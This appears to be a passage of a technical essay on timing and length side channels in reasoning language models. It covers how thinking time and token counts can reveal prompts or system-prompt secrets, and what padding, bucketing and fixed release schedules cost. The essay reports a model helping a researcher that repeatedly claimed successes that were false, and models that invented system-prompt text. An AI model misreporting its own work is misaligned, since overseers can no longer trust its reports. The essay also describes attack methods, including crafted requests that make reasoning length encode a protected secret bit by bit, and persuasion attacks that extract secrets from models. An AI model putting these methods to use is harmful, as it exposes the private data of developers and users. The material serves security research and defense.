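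Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't make the length constant. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that models on commercial servers can still give different results at that setting. An agent amplifies any difference, because one changed tool call alters everything that follows. Akimitsu sent every prompt five times at temperature 0, and the reasoning models still tended to give different answers, while models without reasoning repeated the same wrong one.

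### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

An observer can use only the variation that the prompt causes. Random variation between repeats is noise that hides it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* separates the two by repeating the same tasks. Its researchers selected 27 of their 465 proposed code changes and ran the whole review twice more with every model. They could then compare the variance between code changes with the variance between repeats. The reliability of a single run is

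reliability = V(prompt) / (V(prompt) + V(chance))

where V(prompt) is the variance between the typical results for different prompts and V(chance) is the variance between repeats of the same prompt. Reliability is 1 if every repeat gives the same result, and 0 if the prompt makes no difference.

A chat prompt largely determines both how long the answer tends to be and how unpredictable its length is. A translation of "thank you" into Spanish, for example, can vary much less in length than an article about AI. The Wuhan team trained a small language model to read a prompt and predict the centre and width of the distribution of answer lengths. Its predictions explained 82% of the variance between prompts in the centre and 76% of the variance in the width.

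This may also hold for reasoning models. The team used such predictions to let requests with short expected outputs go first, and tested this on models including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons before answering. On real chat prompts, that model's average delay per token fell by 46% compared with handling requests in order of arrival, so the predictions must have carried some information about how long it would run. The reduction was 80% on Qwen3-30B, which does not reason in the version tested. But the reduction also depends on how busy the server is, so the two figures don't measure how predictable each model's output length was.

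Predicting the length from the prompt is much easier than inferring the prompt from the length. Thousands of prompts may share a median length of 800 tokens, so an observer who knew the median would not know which of them the user had sent. An observer who sees only one run doesn't even know the median. They may be able to distinguish a few broad kinds of request, if those kinds differ enough in typical length.

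### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a service receives two kinds of prompt equally often. Reasoning length follows a log-normal distribution for both, with a median of 500 tokens for one kind and 2,000 for the other. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the length is 0.8 for both, so about two thirds of each kind's lengths fall within a factor of 2.2 of its median. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

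An observer who sees one length should guess the slower kind if it exceeds 1,000 tokens, the point halfway between the medians on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a correct guess is

accuracy = Φ(√n × ln(2,000/500) / (2 × 0.8))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and n is the number of independent observations. With n = 1 the formula gives 81%. Five observations of the same kind of prompt give 97%, if the observer averages the logarithms of the lengths and compares the average with the logarithm of 1,000. Averaging the lengths themselves would work less well, because one very long run could outweigh the other four.

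If the service forced every request to use the same number of reasoning tokens, the observer would be right 50% of the time, however many requests they saw. More random variation also protects the user, but less completely:

| Standard deviation of the log length | One observation (%) | Five observations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81 | 97 |
| 1.2 | 72 | 90 |
| 1.6 | 67 | 83 |

With a standard deviation of 1.6, the observer needs 20 observations instead of five to reach 97% accuracy. Random variation hides the difference much better when the medians are close together. With medians of 500 and 700 and the same standard deviation, one observation gives only 54% accuracy.

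Chat answers suggest that a standard deviation of 0.8 may be too low. A log-normal distribution would need one of about 1.0 to match the Wuhan team's figure for the longest 1% of answers, and about 1.2 to match their figure for the longest 10%. Those figures are averages over many prompts, so a few extreme prompts could have raised them. If reasoning lengths vary as much as chat answers do, the observer's accuracy from one request would be closer to 72% than to 81%.

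The formula also assumes that the five observations are independent, which they aren't if the user sends the same prompt five times. Some of the spread within each kind comes from differences between its prompts, which repeating one prompt can't average out. If half the variance comes from these differences and half from chance, five runs of the same prompt give 87% instead of 97%. Five different prompts of the same kind would be more informative.

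Other sources of error matter less in this example. An observer who typically misjudges the server's speed by 20% would still be right about 80% of the time on a single request. If half the users had chosen a level that multiplied every length by 1.7, and the observer did not know which half, accuracy would fall only to about 79%. The observer could also learn a regular user's level from how long their requests usually take.

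A cap on the reasoning would not help much unless it was very strict. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the observer would still be right 81% of the time, because they only need to know whether a request reached the cap. A cap of 500 tokens would cut off half of the faster requests and 96% of the slower ones, and the observer would still be right 73% of the time.

### Why adaptive thinking widens the leak

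Adaptive thinking saves money and time by shortening the reasoning on easy prompts while preserving it on hard ones, which widens the gap between their typical lengths. If the model in the example barely adapted, with medians of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, one observation would identify the kind of prompt 55% of the time. With medians of 300 and 3,000 and the same random spread of 0.8, it would do so 92% of the time.

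If a model can skip reasoning, whether it does so is another clue to how hard the prompt is. At 20 milliseconds per token, 500 reasoning tokens delay the answer by ten seconds, so an observer can easily tell whether the model reasoned. If the medians are again 500 and 2,000 tokens, and the model skips reasoning on 70% of the easier prompts and 10% of the harder ones, an immediate answer means an easier prompt seven times out of eight. By using this clue, and a cut-off of about 600 tokens when there is a pause, the observer guesses correctly 86% of the time instead of 81%.

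Routing can have the same effect, and it changes speed as well as length. In the WildChat test, routing decisions were a better clue to a user's medical questions than length was, but someone with only response times would first have to infer those decisions.

Adaptive thinking most directly exposes the model's estimate of how much work a request needs. That estimate may have little to do with what the user wants to keep secret. A difficult tax question and a difficult question about an illness might take equally long, so the delay would not reveal which one the user asked. The leak is more serious in a narrow application where the amount of work is itself sensitive, such as a service that approves routine insurance claims quickly but takes longer on suspicious ones.

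### Has anyone inferred a stranger's prompt from thinking time?

No published study seems to have inferred a stranger's prompt, or even its topic, from total hidden thinking time alone. The evidence that this could work is indirect. McDonald and Bar Or reviewed earlier side-channel attacks on language models, which relied on the lengths of individual tokens, the total token count, speed changes caused by efficient inference methods, and stored results shared between users. Zhang and colleagues' work on token counts comes closest, but the models they studied did not reason before answering.

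*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, points out that when a system's running time depends on its input, an attacker can observe that time as well as increase it. Its main example for language models is an attack on speculative decoding that identified queries with over 90% accuracy. That attack used packet sizes and the boundaries between decoding steps rather than a single total.

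*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports the closest passive test of duration alone, in which a program timed another customer's model on the same computer. Across five models, the ranking of outputs by estimated length matched the true ranking with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers calibrated the method on one run of the other customer's software and applied it to a fresh run. This failed about a third of the time because the program couldn't separate the requests. The method estimates the length of the whole output, so it can't distinguish hidden reasoning from visible text.

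A network observer faces a similar problem. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic from AI agents, found that traffic patterns alone did not distinguish the reasoning phase from the answer phase. If the observer knows only the total duration and not the size of the answer, a short answer after long reasoning can look the same as a long answer with no reasoning.

Some evidence supports the separate steps of such an attack. Duration closely tracked the reasoning token count in the chess data, and chat prompts strongly influence typical output length. Green also inferred a secret from thinking time, but he wrote prompts that made the model think longer for one value of the secret than for the other. A passive observer has to rely on the differences that the user's own prompts produce.

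To test this directly, researchers would need to send several kinds of real prompts many times each at a known effort level, so they could separate the effect of the prompt from chance. They would also need to compare prompts on different subjects at equal difficulty. Otherwise, a classifier that seemed to recognise medical questions might only be detecting that the medical questions in the test were harder.

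## Can a hidden instruction or secret be read from thinking time?

A developer's hidden instructions affect how much a model writes and thinks, so a user of the application may be able to learn about those instructions by choosing what to send and timing the replies.

### How instructions change the length

*SEER* (2025), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, tested a system prompt that told models to be concise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this cut the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by more than half. Most other models also reasoned less, but the reductions were generally small and inconsistent.

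Models don't closely follow an exact token target either. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens when told to use 256, and 735 when told to use 1,024. Quadrupling the target increased the length by only 70%, so the problem itself still had a large influence on length.

An instruction that reduces leakage on one model can fail on another. Zhang and colleagues changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" in three classification tasks whose verdicts leaked badly. With exact token counts, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but went from 79.3% to 80.3% on Gemma2-9B.

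Checking an answer against a set of principles can add a lot of text. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of making a model do this. The version trained to reason about the principles generated 1.7 times as many output tokens as the one that was only prompted, and most of the trained version's output was reasoning.

According to Anthropic, guidance about thinking in the system prompt shifts Claude's threshold for thinking on every request in the conversation. To infer such an instruction from its effects, a user would therefore have to compare the application with the same model running without it. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, since a demand for brevity and a lower effort level both shorten the reasoning. An instruction that applies only to some messages is easier to detect, because the user can compare two of their own messages.

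### Counting broken rules

Hidden rules about what a message may contain are instructions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the number of rules a message breaks could be inferred from the length of the explanation, but they did not test this.

Suppose each broken rule adds 60 tokens to an explanation, and the lengths of explanations for the same number of violations have a standard deviation of 60 tokens. Someone looking only at length could then tell two violations from three only 69% of the time, but none from four 98% of the time.

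An application might hide a reasoning model's thinking and show only "message not accepted", so the user would not see how many rules the message broke. If the model checks every rule and spends longer on the broken ones, the wait would grow with the number of violations. If it stops at the first clear violation, a message that breaks several rules might get a faster answer than one that breaks none. The user would have to find out which pattern applies, and even then the number of violations would not reveal what the rules say.

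### One byte from the length of the reasoning

In May 2026, Matthew Green described a more direct method in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. If a user can get a model to reason more for one value of a secret than for the other, the amount of reasoning reveals the value, even when the visible answer is the same.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) proves a general version of this principle. Under the paper's assumptions, an observer can learn something about which of two secrets is present if the secrets produce different averages of an observable quantity, such as total bytes, and the added noise is too small to erase the difference.

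Green put a secret byte (eight binary digits, or bits) in an application's instructions and strictly forbade the model to reveal it. His requests led the model to do a simple computation if a particular bit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible output either way. He ran ten trials for each bit, 80 in total, and compared the sizes of the encrypted reasoning blocks that came back. A short block indicated a 0 and a long block a 1.

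Green reports that he could extract secrets that were actually in an application's instructions, though he presents the results as charts and not as an error rate. Guessing would get all eight bits right once in 256 attempts on average.

He found a very similar signal in the time before the response arrived. This is plausible if the two amounts of reasoning differ enough. At the 60 to 92 tokens per second in the chess data, 200 reasoning tokens take two to three seconds and 4,000 take 43 to 67 seconds. Ordinary changes in server speed would not make one look like the other.

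The wide gap makes the method reliable. In the earlier invented example, the medians were 500 and 2,000 reasoning tokens, and accuracy was 81%. At that accuracy, an attacker who made one request per bit would get a whole byte right only 18% of the time. With a twentyfold gap and the same random spread, accuracy would be 97% per bit and 78% per byte. Three requests per bit would raise the accuracy per byte to over 99%, if the trials were independent.

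Telling the model not to reveal the secret doesn't prevent this, because the model can keep the secret out of its visible answer and still use it in its hidden reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found a similar difference between answers and reasoning when models had to guard a password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed the password in its answers to users who hadn't supplied it, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained information about the password.

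### What the experiment did not extract

Green had planted the secret, so he could check the result. He also wrote the application's instructions. The charts cover one byte, enough to demonstrate the effect but not to show how often it would fail with other secrets, other models or instructions that leave less room for unusual requests.

Green then tried to recover the providers' own system prompts and failed. He concluded that GPT and Claude models have no such prompt when a developer calls them through the programming interface. The models still answered that they had one, and they generated plausible but made-up text when pressed. The model helping him run the tests repeatedly reported successes that turned out to be false.

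Measuring thinking time can't show whether a model has invented the instructions it is reasoning about. The model can reason about the letters of an invented first sentence just as it would about those of a real one, so the long and short delays will encode the invented sentence. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model invents the same sentence each time. A researcher would also have to run the test on a model known to have no secret and check that the test produced no answer.

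Green did not test the ChatGPT or Claude websites, which he says do have system prompts, so his experiment doesn't show whether anyone can read those prompts from thinking time.

The method is also slow. A random code of 16 letters and digits contains about 95 bits, so at ten requests per bit it would take about 950 requests, or eight hours at 30 seconds each. A system prompt of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 160,000 requests and 56 days. An attacker who could guess likely text would need fewer requests, but a service might notice thousands of strange requests from one account.

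At the same rate, it would take only ten requests to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a shopping assistant is instructed to favour its owner's products. This seems a more realistic use of the method than copying out a whole prompt, although a customer would still have to rule out an invented answer.

### How the providers responded

Green reported the length signal to OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a separate finding that their services accepted encrypted reasoning blocks in sessions other than the ones that produced them. OpenAI told him that his report was not reproducible. He sent his scripts, but too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding, but said it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green called this a fine decision, except that it meant trusting application developers.

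OpenAI's reply doesn't establish whether its staff would have seen the effect with his scripts. Anthropic's reply is about who should deal with the problem, and it would make sense even if the experiment worked every time.

The finding about reused blocks was more serious than the replies suggested. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) built on it to recover hidden reasoning, including real passwords and access keys from logs that developers had posted publicly. After they informed the providers, they could no longer carry out the attack. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes later restrictions, mainly intended to stop competitors from copying Claude's reasoning. On Fable 5.2, for example, the service rejects a reasoning block if the preceding conversation has changed, and only the account that created the block, or a linked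 account, can use it.

These restrictions don't remove the length signal, because they don't change how long the model thinks.

### Has anyone repeated the length test?

No published study seems to have repeated Green's length test. The closest independent evidence comes from Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, who measured the length of visible answers rather than thinking time. They gave models a secret digit to protect, then had them answer 178 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations. A program trained on the model's responses tried to infer the digit from response length alone. The table shows how often it was right (in percent), where chance is 10%:

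| Model | Response length | With digits deleted | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68.8 | 71.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 57.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.8 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22.5 | 26.3 | 15.0 |

For the middle column, the researchers deleted every digit from the responses before measuring them, so the program could not succeed by spotting the secret in the text. For the last column, they retrained it with the secrets assigned at random, and its success fell to about chance. Each figure is based on 80 test cases, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which makes the order of the middle models uncertain.

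Fairoze and colleagues propose that a secret digit affects the length of an answer to an unrelated question because a model told to protect a value avoids it, which distorts the rest of its output in a way that depends on the value. In a related test with two-digit secrets, a program that read the full responses could recover the number the model was supposed to protect, but not other two-digit numbers in the same context.

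Their results don't confirm Green's, because a visible answer and hidden reasoning can vary for different reasons. They go further in one respect, since the prompts were ordinary and did not mention the secret. But the program had seen all ten possible secrets in training, and a longer secret would be much harder to infer from length.

Another of their experiments, which is closer to Green's principle, used an attack prompt that tied a visible feature of the reply to the first digit of a Social Security number stored in an assistant's files. The attack worked in 62 of 70 trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never stated the number openly. It worked in 68 of 70 on Claude Opus 4.6, but that model also wrote out the number in 69 trials, so the attacker hardly needed a hidden signal. An attacker can therefore make some models signal part of a secret they won't state, at least when the signal is visible.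 It is still an open question whether thinking time works as reliably.

### Does it matter if prompts should not contain secrets?

Like Anthropic, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to be careful about what they put in a prompt. It warns that a system prompt is not a secret and that developers must not store passwords or access keys in one. A developer who follows this advice has no password or access key in the prompt for thinking time to reveal.

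Attackers could also talk many models into revealing a secret, which would be much faster than making hundreds of timed requests. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random 16-character code and ordered them never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to give up the code, and 296 of them printed it in plain text. Another 50 had not revealed it, and the researchers dropped the other 17. A model counted as leaking if it printed the code even once, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

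Thinking time matters more as a signal when an attacker can't persuade the model to reveal the secret in its reply. For example, an application might block any reply that contains the secret, or let the model answer only "approved" or "declined". A filter that reads the reply can stop the model from printing a code, but it can't catch a difference that appears only as a 40-second delay. Stronger protection of the visible text therefore makes thinking time more useful to an attacker relative to the text, although it doesn't make the signal any clearer.

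Developers also can't always follow the advice to keep secrets out of prompts. They can store a password elsewhere, but a model has to see a confidential policy to follow it. An assistant that manages someone's calendar, email and medical appointments needs access to their private information, and it may exchange messages with strangers on their behalf. In that case, the secret belongs to the user, who didn't choose where the developer put it.

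Fairoze and colleagues tested whether routine answers from Claude Opus 4.6 revealed which personal memories the model had been given about a user. Their program detected 64% of the memories that were present, but also wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. The program used the text of the answers rather than their timing, and the test covered only one user's profile. Still, the result shows that personal information in a model's context can affect answers that never mention it.

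Developers who respond to a warning with a stricter secrecy instruction could make the secret easier to recover. With a two-digit secret on Claude Opus 4.6, the program that read the full responses identified 5% of the digits when the model had a one-line instruction, 43% with the default wording and 64% with a long, formal policy, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers had trained the program only on the default wording, which may explain part of the low result for the one-line instruction, but not the high result for the formal policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked between 66% and 71% of the digits whatever the wording. Nobody has shown that the same happens with thinking time, but it might, because a long policy gives a reasoning model more to consider.

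Anthropic's position is therefore reasonable for passwords and keys, where developers can avoid the problem entirely, but weaker for private data and confidential rules that the model needs to do its job.

### Checking a request before reasoning about it

Green argues that better encryption can't fix the length signal, because the signal comes from the reasoning itself. The best remedy he can offer is a policy check that runs before the model reasons about a request. If the check rejects every request that would make the reasoning depend on a secret, the user can't measure a delay that depends on the secret.

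Applying a policy often takes reasoning too, as Green points out. A keyword filter could reject messages that mention the secret directly, but a user can refer to it indirectly or hide the request in a puzzle. Recognising such a request requires working out what it would make the model do.

Many legitimate requests also depend on a secret. A tutoring application has to compare a student's work with a hidden answer key, and a negotiating assistant has to weigh an offer against the lowest price its client will accept. A check that rejected all such requests would make both applications useless.

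A check that uses reasoning takes longer on some requests than on others. This is harmless if the time depends only on the user's message, but if the check can see the secret, the time may depend on the secret too. In the password tests, models often went over the password in their reasoning even when they correctly refused to help. If a model spent longer on a nearly correct password than on an obviously wrong one, the time it took to refuse would help an attacker guess the password.

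A developer can avoid this by including the type of secret in the check's input, but not its value. If the input specifies only that the secret is a four-digit code, the check can't systematically take longer for 7391 than for 2048, because it receives the same input for both. But the main model still has the code, so the check must detect every dangerous request from the user's message alone.

In simple cases, an ordinary program can replace the model's judgement. Serpa and colleagues recommend enforcing critical behaviour outside the model with deterministic checks. A shop could keep its discount codes in a database, have a program compare them with what the customer typed, and tell the model only whether the code is valid. The model's thinking time could then reveal only whether the code is valid, which the customer learns anyway. The negotiating assistant is harder to protect. A program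 can test whether an offer meets the minimum price, but a model that has to propose compromises needs some idea of what its client would accept.

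## What would it take to hide the length, and at what cost?

A service could hide the length of its responses completely by making every response take the same time and carry the same number of bytes. Every request would then take as long as the slowest one, so providers have adopted remedies that add much less overhead but also hide much less.

### Padding every packet

McDonald and Bar Or warned 28 providers in June 2025 that packet sizes and timings could reveal the topic of a conversation. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft changed their services between August and October, while some others declined or never replied. According to Microsoft, OpenAI added random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, in a field called "obfuscation". Microsoft copied this for the models it hosts, and Mistral added a field called "p" with a similar effect.

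The random text disguises the length of each token, which Weiss and colleagues needed to reconstruct answers, but it doesn't change the total duration. If the model takes 6.5 seconds to finish a 300-token answer, the last packet still leaves after 6.5 seconds, however many extra bytes it carries.

Padding of this kind doesn't hide the total size well either, because the random amounts average out over a long answer. Suppose the service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each of 300 pieces. The padding totals 4,650 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of only 160. An observer who subtracts the average knows the length of the text to within about 160 bytes, or 13% of a 1,200-byte answer. If each piece holds one token, the observer can also count the packets to get the length in tokens.

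McDonald and Bar Or tested the padding on GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft, by recording traffic with and without it. Padding lowered the score of a classifier that used both sizes and timing from 97.5% to 92.9%. They suspect that the remaining signal comes from timing and from sizes added up over many packets. They think this signal is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

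They also simulated two other remedies on recorded traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.2% to 94.8%, and lowered the scores for most other models far more. Inserting fake packets at random intervals lowered the average timing-only score from 75.3% to 71.9%. The largest drop among the eight models was from 83.6% to 75.9%, for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers. The score for Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by half a point, and the score for Mistral Large rose slightly. The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

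Neither grouping tokens nor adding fake packets changes when the answer ends, because a group of five tokens is sent when the fifth is ready and the fake packets go between the real ones. Microsoft also advises worried users to choose services that don't stream. That removes the intervals between packets but not the total duration, and Zhang and colleagues needed only the duration and the message sizes for their attacks on translations and verdicts.

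### Matching the longest answer

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much longer translations would take if a system hid their language by delaying every answer until the slowest language would have finished. On Tower, the average response would take 93% longer, because Korean, the slowest language, takes about twice as many tokens as the others. On M2M100 and MBart50, whose tokenizers produce more similar token counts across languages, the average increase would be only about 13%.

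The slowdown therefore depends on which supported language takes the most tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Odia takes about five times as many tokens as English, so a service would have to make its English answers about five times slower to hide whether a user was translating into English or Odia. It could leave Odia out, but then a slow answer would identify Odia speakers.

A delay alone would not be enough, because the ratio of output to input bytes identifies the language about 70% of the time on Tower. To hide that ratio too, Tower would have to pad its answers to the length of Russian ones, which would add 67% more bytes on average. The other two models support Hindi, whose text takes even more bytes, so they would have to add 108%. Padding text uses little bandwidth and delays use no additional computing, so the main drawback for users would be the wait. Zhang and colleagues calculated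 these overheads but did not run the attack again on padded traffic.

For verdicts, the easier remedy of asking for a 60-word explanation weakened their attack on GPT-4o but not on Gemma2-9B. They chose 60 words because it was the median length of the three-sentence explanations in their examples. The prompt still contained examples with short explanations for one class and long ones for the other, and Gemma's explanations apparently still followed that pattern. Developers can use this remedy without the provider's help, but they must test whether it works on the model they use.

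### Why random delays are a poor substitute

A service could add a random delay to each response instead of slowing them all to the same speed, but the delays may need to be long. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured the delays needed against a related attack. Services often store the processed form of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same text, which makes the response start sooner. If customers share this store, an attacker can tell from a fast response that someone else recently sent the text. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1, which means guessing right 55% of the time, required an average random delay 9 to 16 times as long as the time difference it was hiding.

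A short calculation gives a similar result. Suppose a request takes one of two fixed times, and the service adds a delay drawn from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. The best possible advantage from one observation is

advantage = 1 − e^(−gap / average delay)

An advantage of 0.1 requires an average delay of 9.5 times the gap. In the earlier invented example, the medians were 500 and 2,000 reasoning tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, that is a gap of 30 seconds, so the average delay would have to be nearly five minutes.

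The protection is also much weaker when an observer can time the same request repeatedly. With ten timings, the observer can keep only the fastest response, which probably had a short delay. The observer's advantage then rises from 0.1 to 0.65, which means about 83% of guesses are correct.

### Releasing answers at fixed times

A service can instead hold each finished answer until the next time on a fixed schedule. If there are k possible durations, a single duration D can reveal at most log₂ k bits about a secret S:

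I(S;D) ≤ H(D) ≤ log₂ k

An observation can't reveal more than the observer's uncertainty about it beforehand, and that uncertainty is greatest when all k durations are equally likely.

Suppose the service releases answers only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds after the request. With seven possible values, one duration reveals at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The service holds a 9-second answer until 16 seconds and a 33-second answer until 64. For any answer that takes more than one second, the total time less than doubles. If durations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each step, total waiting time rises by about 39%. The relative delay is larger for very short answers, since a reply that is ready after 0.3 seconds is still held for the full second. If an answer takes longer than 64 seconds, the service must either cut it off or add an eighth step, which raises the limit to 3 bits.

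This technique comes from research on protecting cryptographic keys, where it is called bucketing. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) proposed it in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) described a wrapper for any program that delays its outputs to limit how much information their timing reveals. The operator can make that limit as small as they like, but a lower limit makes the outputs slower.

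*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to services with many clients. The wrapper predicts when a response will be ready and holds it until that time. The prediction can depend on any public information. A network observer can already see the size of a request to a language model, so the service could schedule a later release for a long document than for a one-line question without revealing anything new to that observer.

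### How much protection does a schedule give?

A schedule with seven values can reveal at most 2.81 bits. That limit is reassuring when the secret is a 256-bit key, but the schedule could still reveal a verdict or the answer to a yes-or-no question about a person's health, because each is only one bit.

The table applies several schedules to the same two kinds of prompt, ignoring the start-up delay. Their medians are 10 and 40 seconds of reasoning, and the random spread is 0.8, as before:

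| Release times (seconds) | Limit (bits) | Correct guesses (%) | Wait at the faster median (seconds) | Wait at the slower median (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When ready | none | 81 | 10 | 40 |
| 1, 2, 4, up to 512 | 3.32 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 16, 128, 1,024 | 1.58 | 80 | 16 | 128 |
| 8, 64, 512 | 1.58 | 68 | 64 | 64 |
| 256 only | 0 | 50 | 256 | 256 |

Doubling steps barely help here. The observer's best cut-off without a schedule is 20 seconds, and a boundary at 16 seconds separates the two kinds of request almost as well. Two of the schedules have three release times and the same limit in bits, but one protects users much better because the median times for both kinds fall within the same step. The provider therefore has to know which requests it wants to make indistinguishable, but a general assistant handles thousands of kinds, and no set of boundaries suits them all.

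A single release time hides everything but is extremely slow. Even at 256 seconds, the service would have to cut off 1% of the slower requests, while the typical fast request would take more than 25 times as long as necessary. Real output lengths may be worse than this example. For the chat answers the Wuhan team measured, covering 99% of the answers to an average prompt would make the median answer almost 11 times slower.

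The limit also applies to only one response. Over n responses it is n × log₂ k, or 281 bits for 100 responses and seven release times. The true limit is much lower if someone repeats the same request and the durations vary independently, because only the number of responses at each release time then matters, not their order. There are about 1.7 billion possible tallies for 100 responses, which gives at most 31 bits. This lower limit doesn't apply to someone who chooses a different request each time, as Matthew Green did. Even with two release times, they could read a secret one bit at a time if a 0 led to the early release and a 1 to the late one.

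All of this assumes that the server releases answers exactly on schedule. If an answer that finishes just before the deadline goes out a few milliseconds later than one that has been waiting, precise measurements can reveal the difference. Network jitter hides such small differences from a distant observer, but less well if the observer can average many responses.

### Streaming without a visible end

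Holding an answer until it is complete would prevent streaming. The service can instead send the visible text in packets of equal size at a constant rate. When the text runs out, it fills the packets with dummy bytes until the next scheduled stopping time. The user's application discards the dummy bytes, so the user can read the answer as it arrives. An eavesdropper sees only a steady stream that stops on schedule.

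*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* describes a similar 2012 defense for web pages, called BuFLO, which sends packets of constant length at a fixed rate for at least a set time. This takes a lot of bandwidth for web pages with large images but little for text. A 200-byte packet every 50 milliseconds for 64 seconds comes to about a quarter of a megabyte.

The service has to send packets slowly enough for the model to keep up, or fill the gaps with dummy packets. The user's behaviour can also reveal when the answer ended. If a follow-up question goes out 12 seconds into a 64-second stream, an eavesdropper can infer that the answer had probably ended by then. An agent that starts its next step as soon as it has the answer would reveal the end almost exactly. To prevent this, its software would have to wait until the stream's scheduled end, and the delays would add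 up over the steps of a task.

Pouryousef and colleagues likewise conclude that defenses have to shape the whole traffic profile, because attackers can combine sizes, timing, bursts and rates. A constant stream shapes the whole profile of one response, but an observer can still see the number of responses and the pauses between them.

### Hiding how long a model thinks

Dummy packets could hide thinking time from an eavesdropper if the service sent them during the reasoning as well as the answer. They can't hide it from the user, who sees when the first word appears, so a service that wants to stop users from measuring it has to delay the answer.

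Delaying only the first word can still reveal when the reasoning ended. Suppose it ends after 40 seconds, and the service holds the first word until 64 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the model could generate 1,200 tokens during those 24 seconds. If the service then sends everything it has, the size of that burst reveals how long the answer had been waiting. *Mirage* (2026), a defense against attacks on stored prompts, avoids this problem by adding the same delay to every piece of the response, so the answer arrives later but at its normal pace.

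Waiting after the model stops takes the service almost no computing, but it hides the length of the reasoning only from people who time the response. A program on the same computer, like the one that timed another customer's model from a separate graphics processor, could still detect when the model stopped. Other customers may notice too. Sun and Xiao found that when a stored prompt saves the server some work, every request queued behind it finishes earlier, even if the service disguises the response that used the stored prompt. In one test on an idle server, all 16 waiting requests finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Reasoning that ends early also frees capacity, though nobody seems to have tested whether another customer could use this to measure its length.

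The service could instead have the model generate dummy tokens as filler. This would also hide the length from many of these observers, but it uses computing time and slows down other requests in the batch. If each allowed length is double the last and the service pads every response to the next allowed length, it generates about 39% more reasoning tokens, under the same assumption as before about how lengths are distributed. Filler is also easy to predict, so speculative decoding could generate it faster than real reasoning. The total time would then still depend on the amount of filler, unless the service released answers at set times.

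Giving every request the same thinking budget would need no schedule, but the model would have to use exactly that budget, wasting tokens on easy questions and stopping too early on hard ones. As a compromise, the service could offer budgets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 reasoning tokens and pad any unused part, which would limit the leak to two bits per response. The server would have to enforce these budgets because models don't follow token targets exactly.

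Providers have moved in the opposite direction, towards adaptive thinking. Sun and Xiao prove that, for stored prompts, any benefit a customer can observe from other customers' text also reveals something about that text. Adaptive thinking involves a similar tradeoff, because a faster answer to an easy question also reveals that the question was easy.

A service could preserve some of that benefit by basing the release time on the effort level the user chooses instead of the model's estimate of difficulty. If "low" always took 10 seconds and "high" always took 90, the duration would reveal only which level the user had chosen. Users would have to judge the difficulty themselves, and they would wait 90 seconds for an easy question sent at "high". A fixed wait may be acceptable for a narrow application with one sensitive decision, such as the insurance service that takes longer over suspicious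 claims, since customers rarely need an answer within seconds.

### Rounded counts and honest bills

These delays hide nothing from a developer who can read the exact number of reasoning tokens in the response, so the service would have to round that number as well. Over the range of counts in Ben_B's chess data, rounding up to multiples of 64 leaves 330 possible values, or at most 8.4 bits, compared with 14.4 bits for exact counts. Rounding up to powers of two leaves 12 values, or 3.6 bits. Neither kind of rounding would have stopped Green's method, which needs only two counts that are far apart.

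Rounding has to cover everything derived from the count. The encrypted reasoning block must grow in the same steps, and it must be impossible to recover the hidden token count by subtracting the visible one. The charge must be rounded too, because a customer who knows the price per token can divide an exact charge by it to get the number of tokens. Sun and Xiao therefore include usage fields and billing records among the things that must look the same whether or not there is a secret to find.

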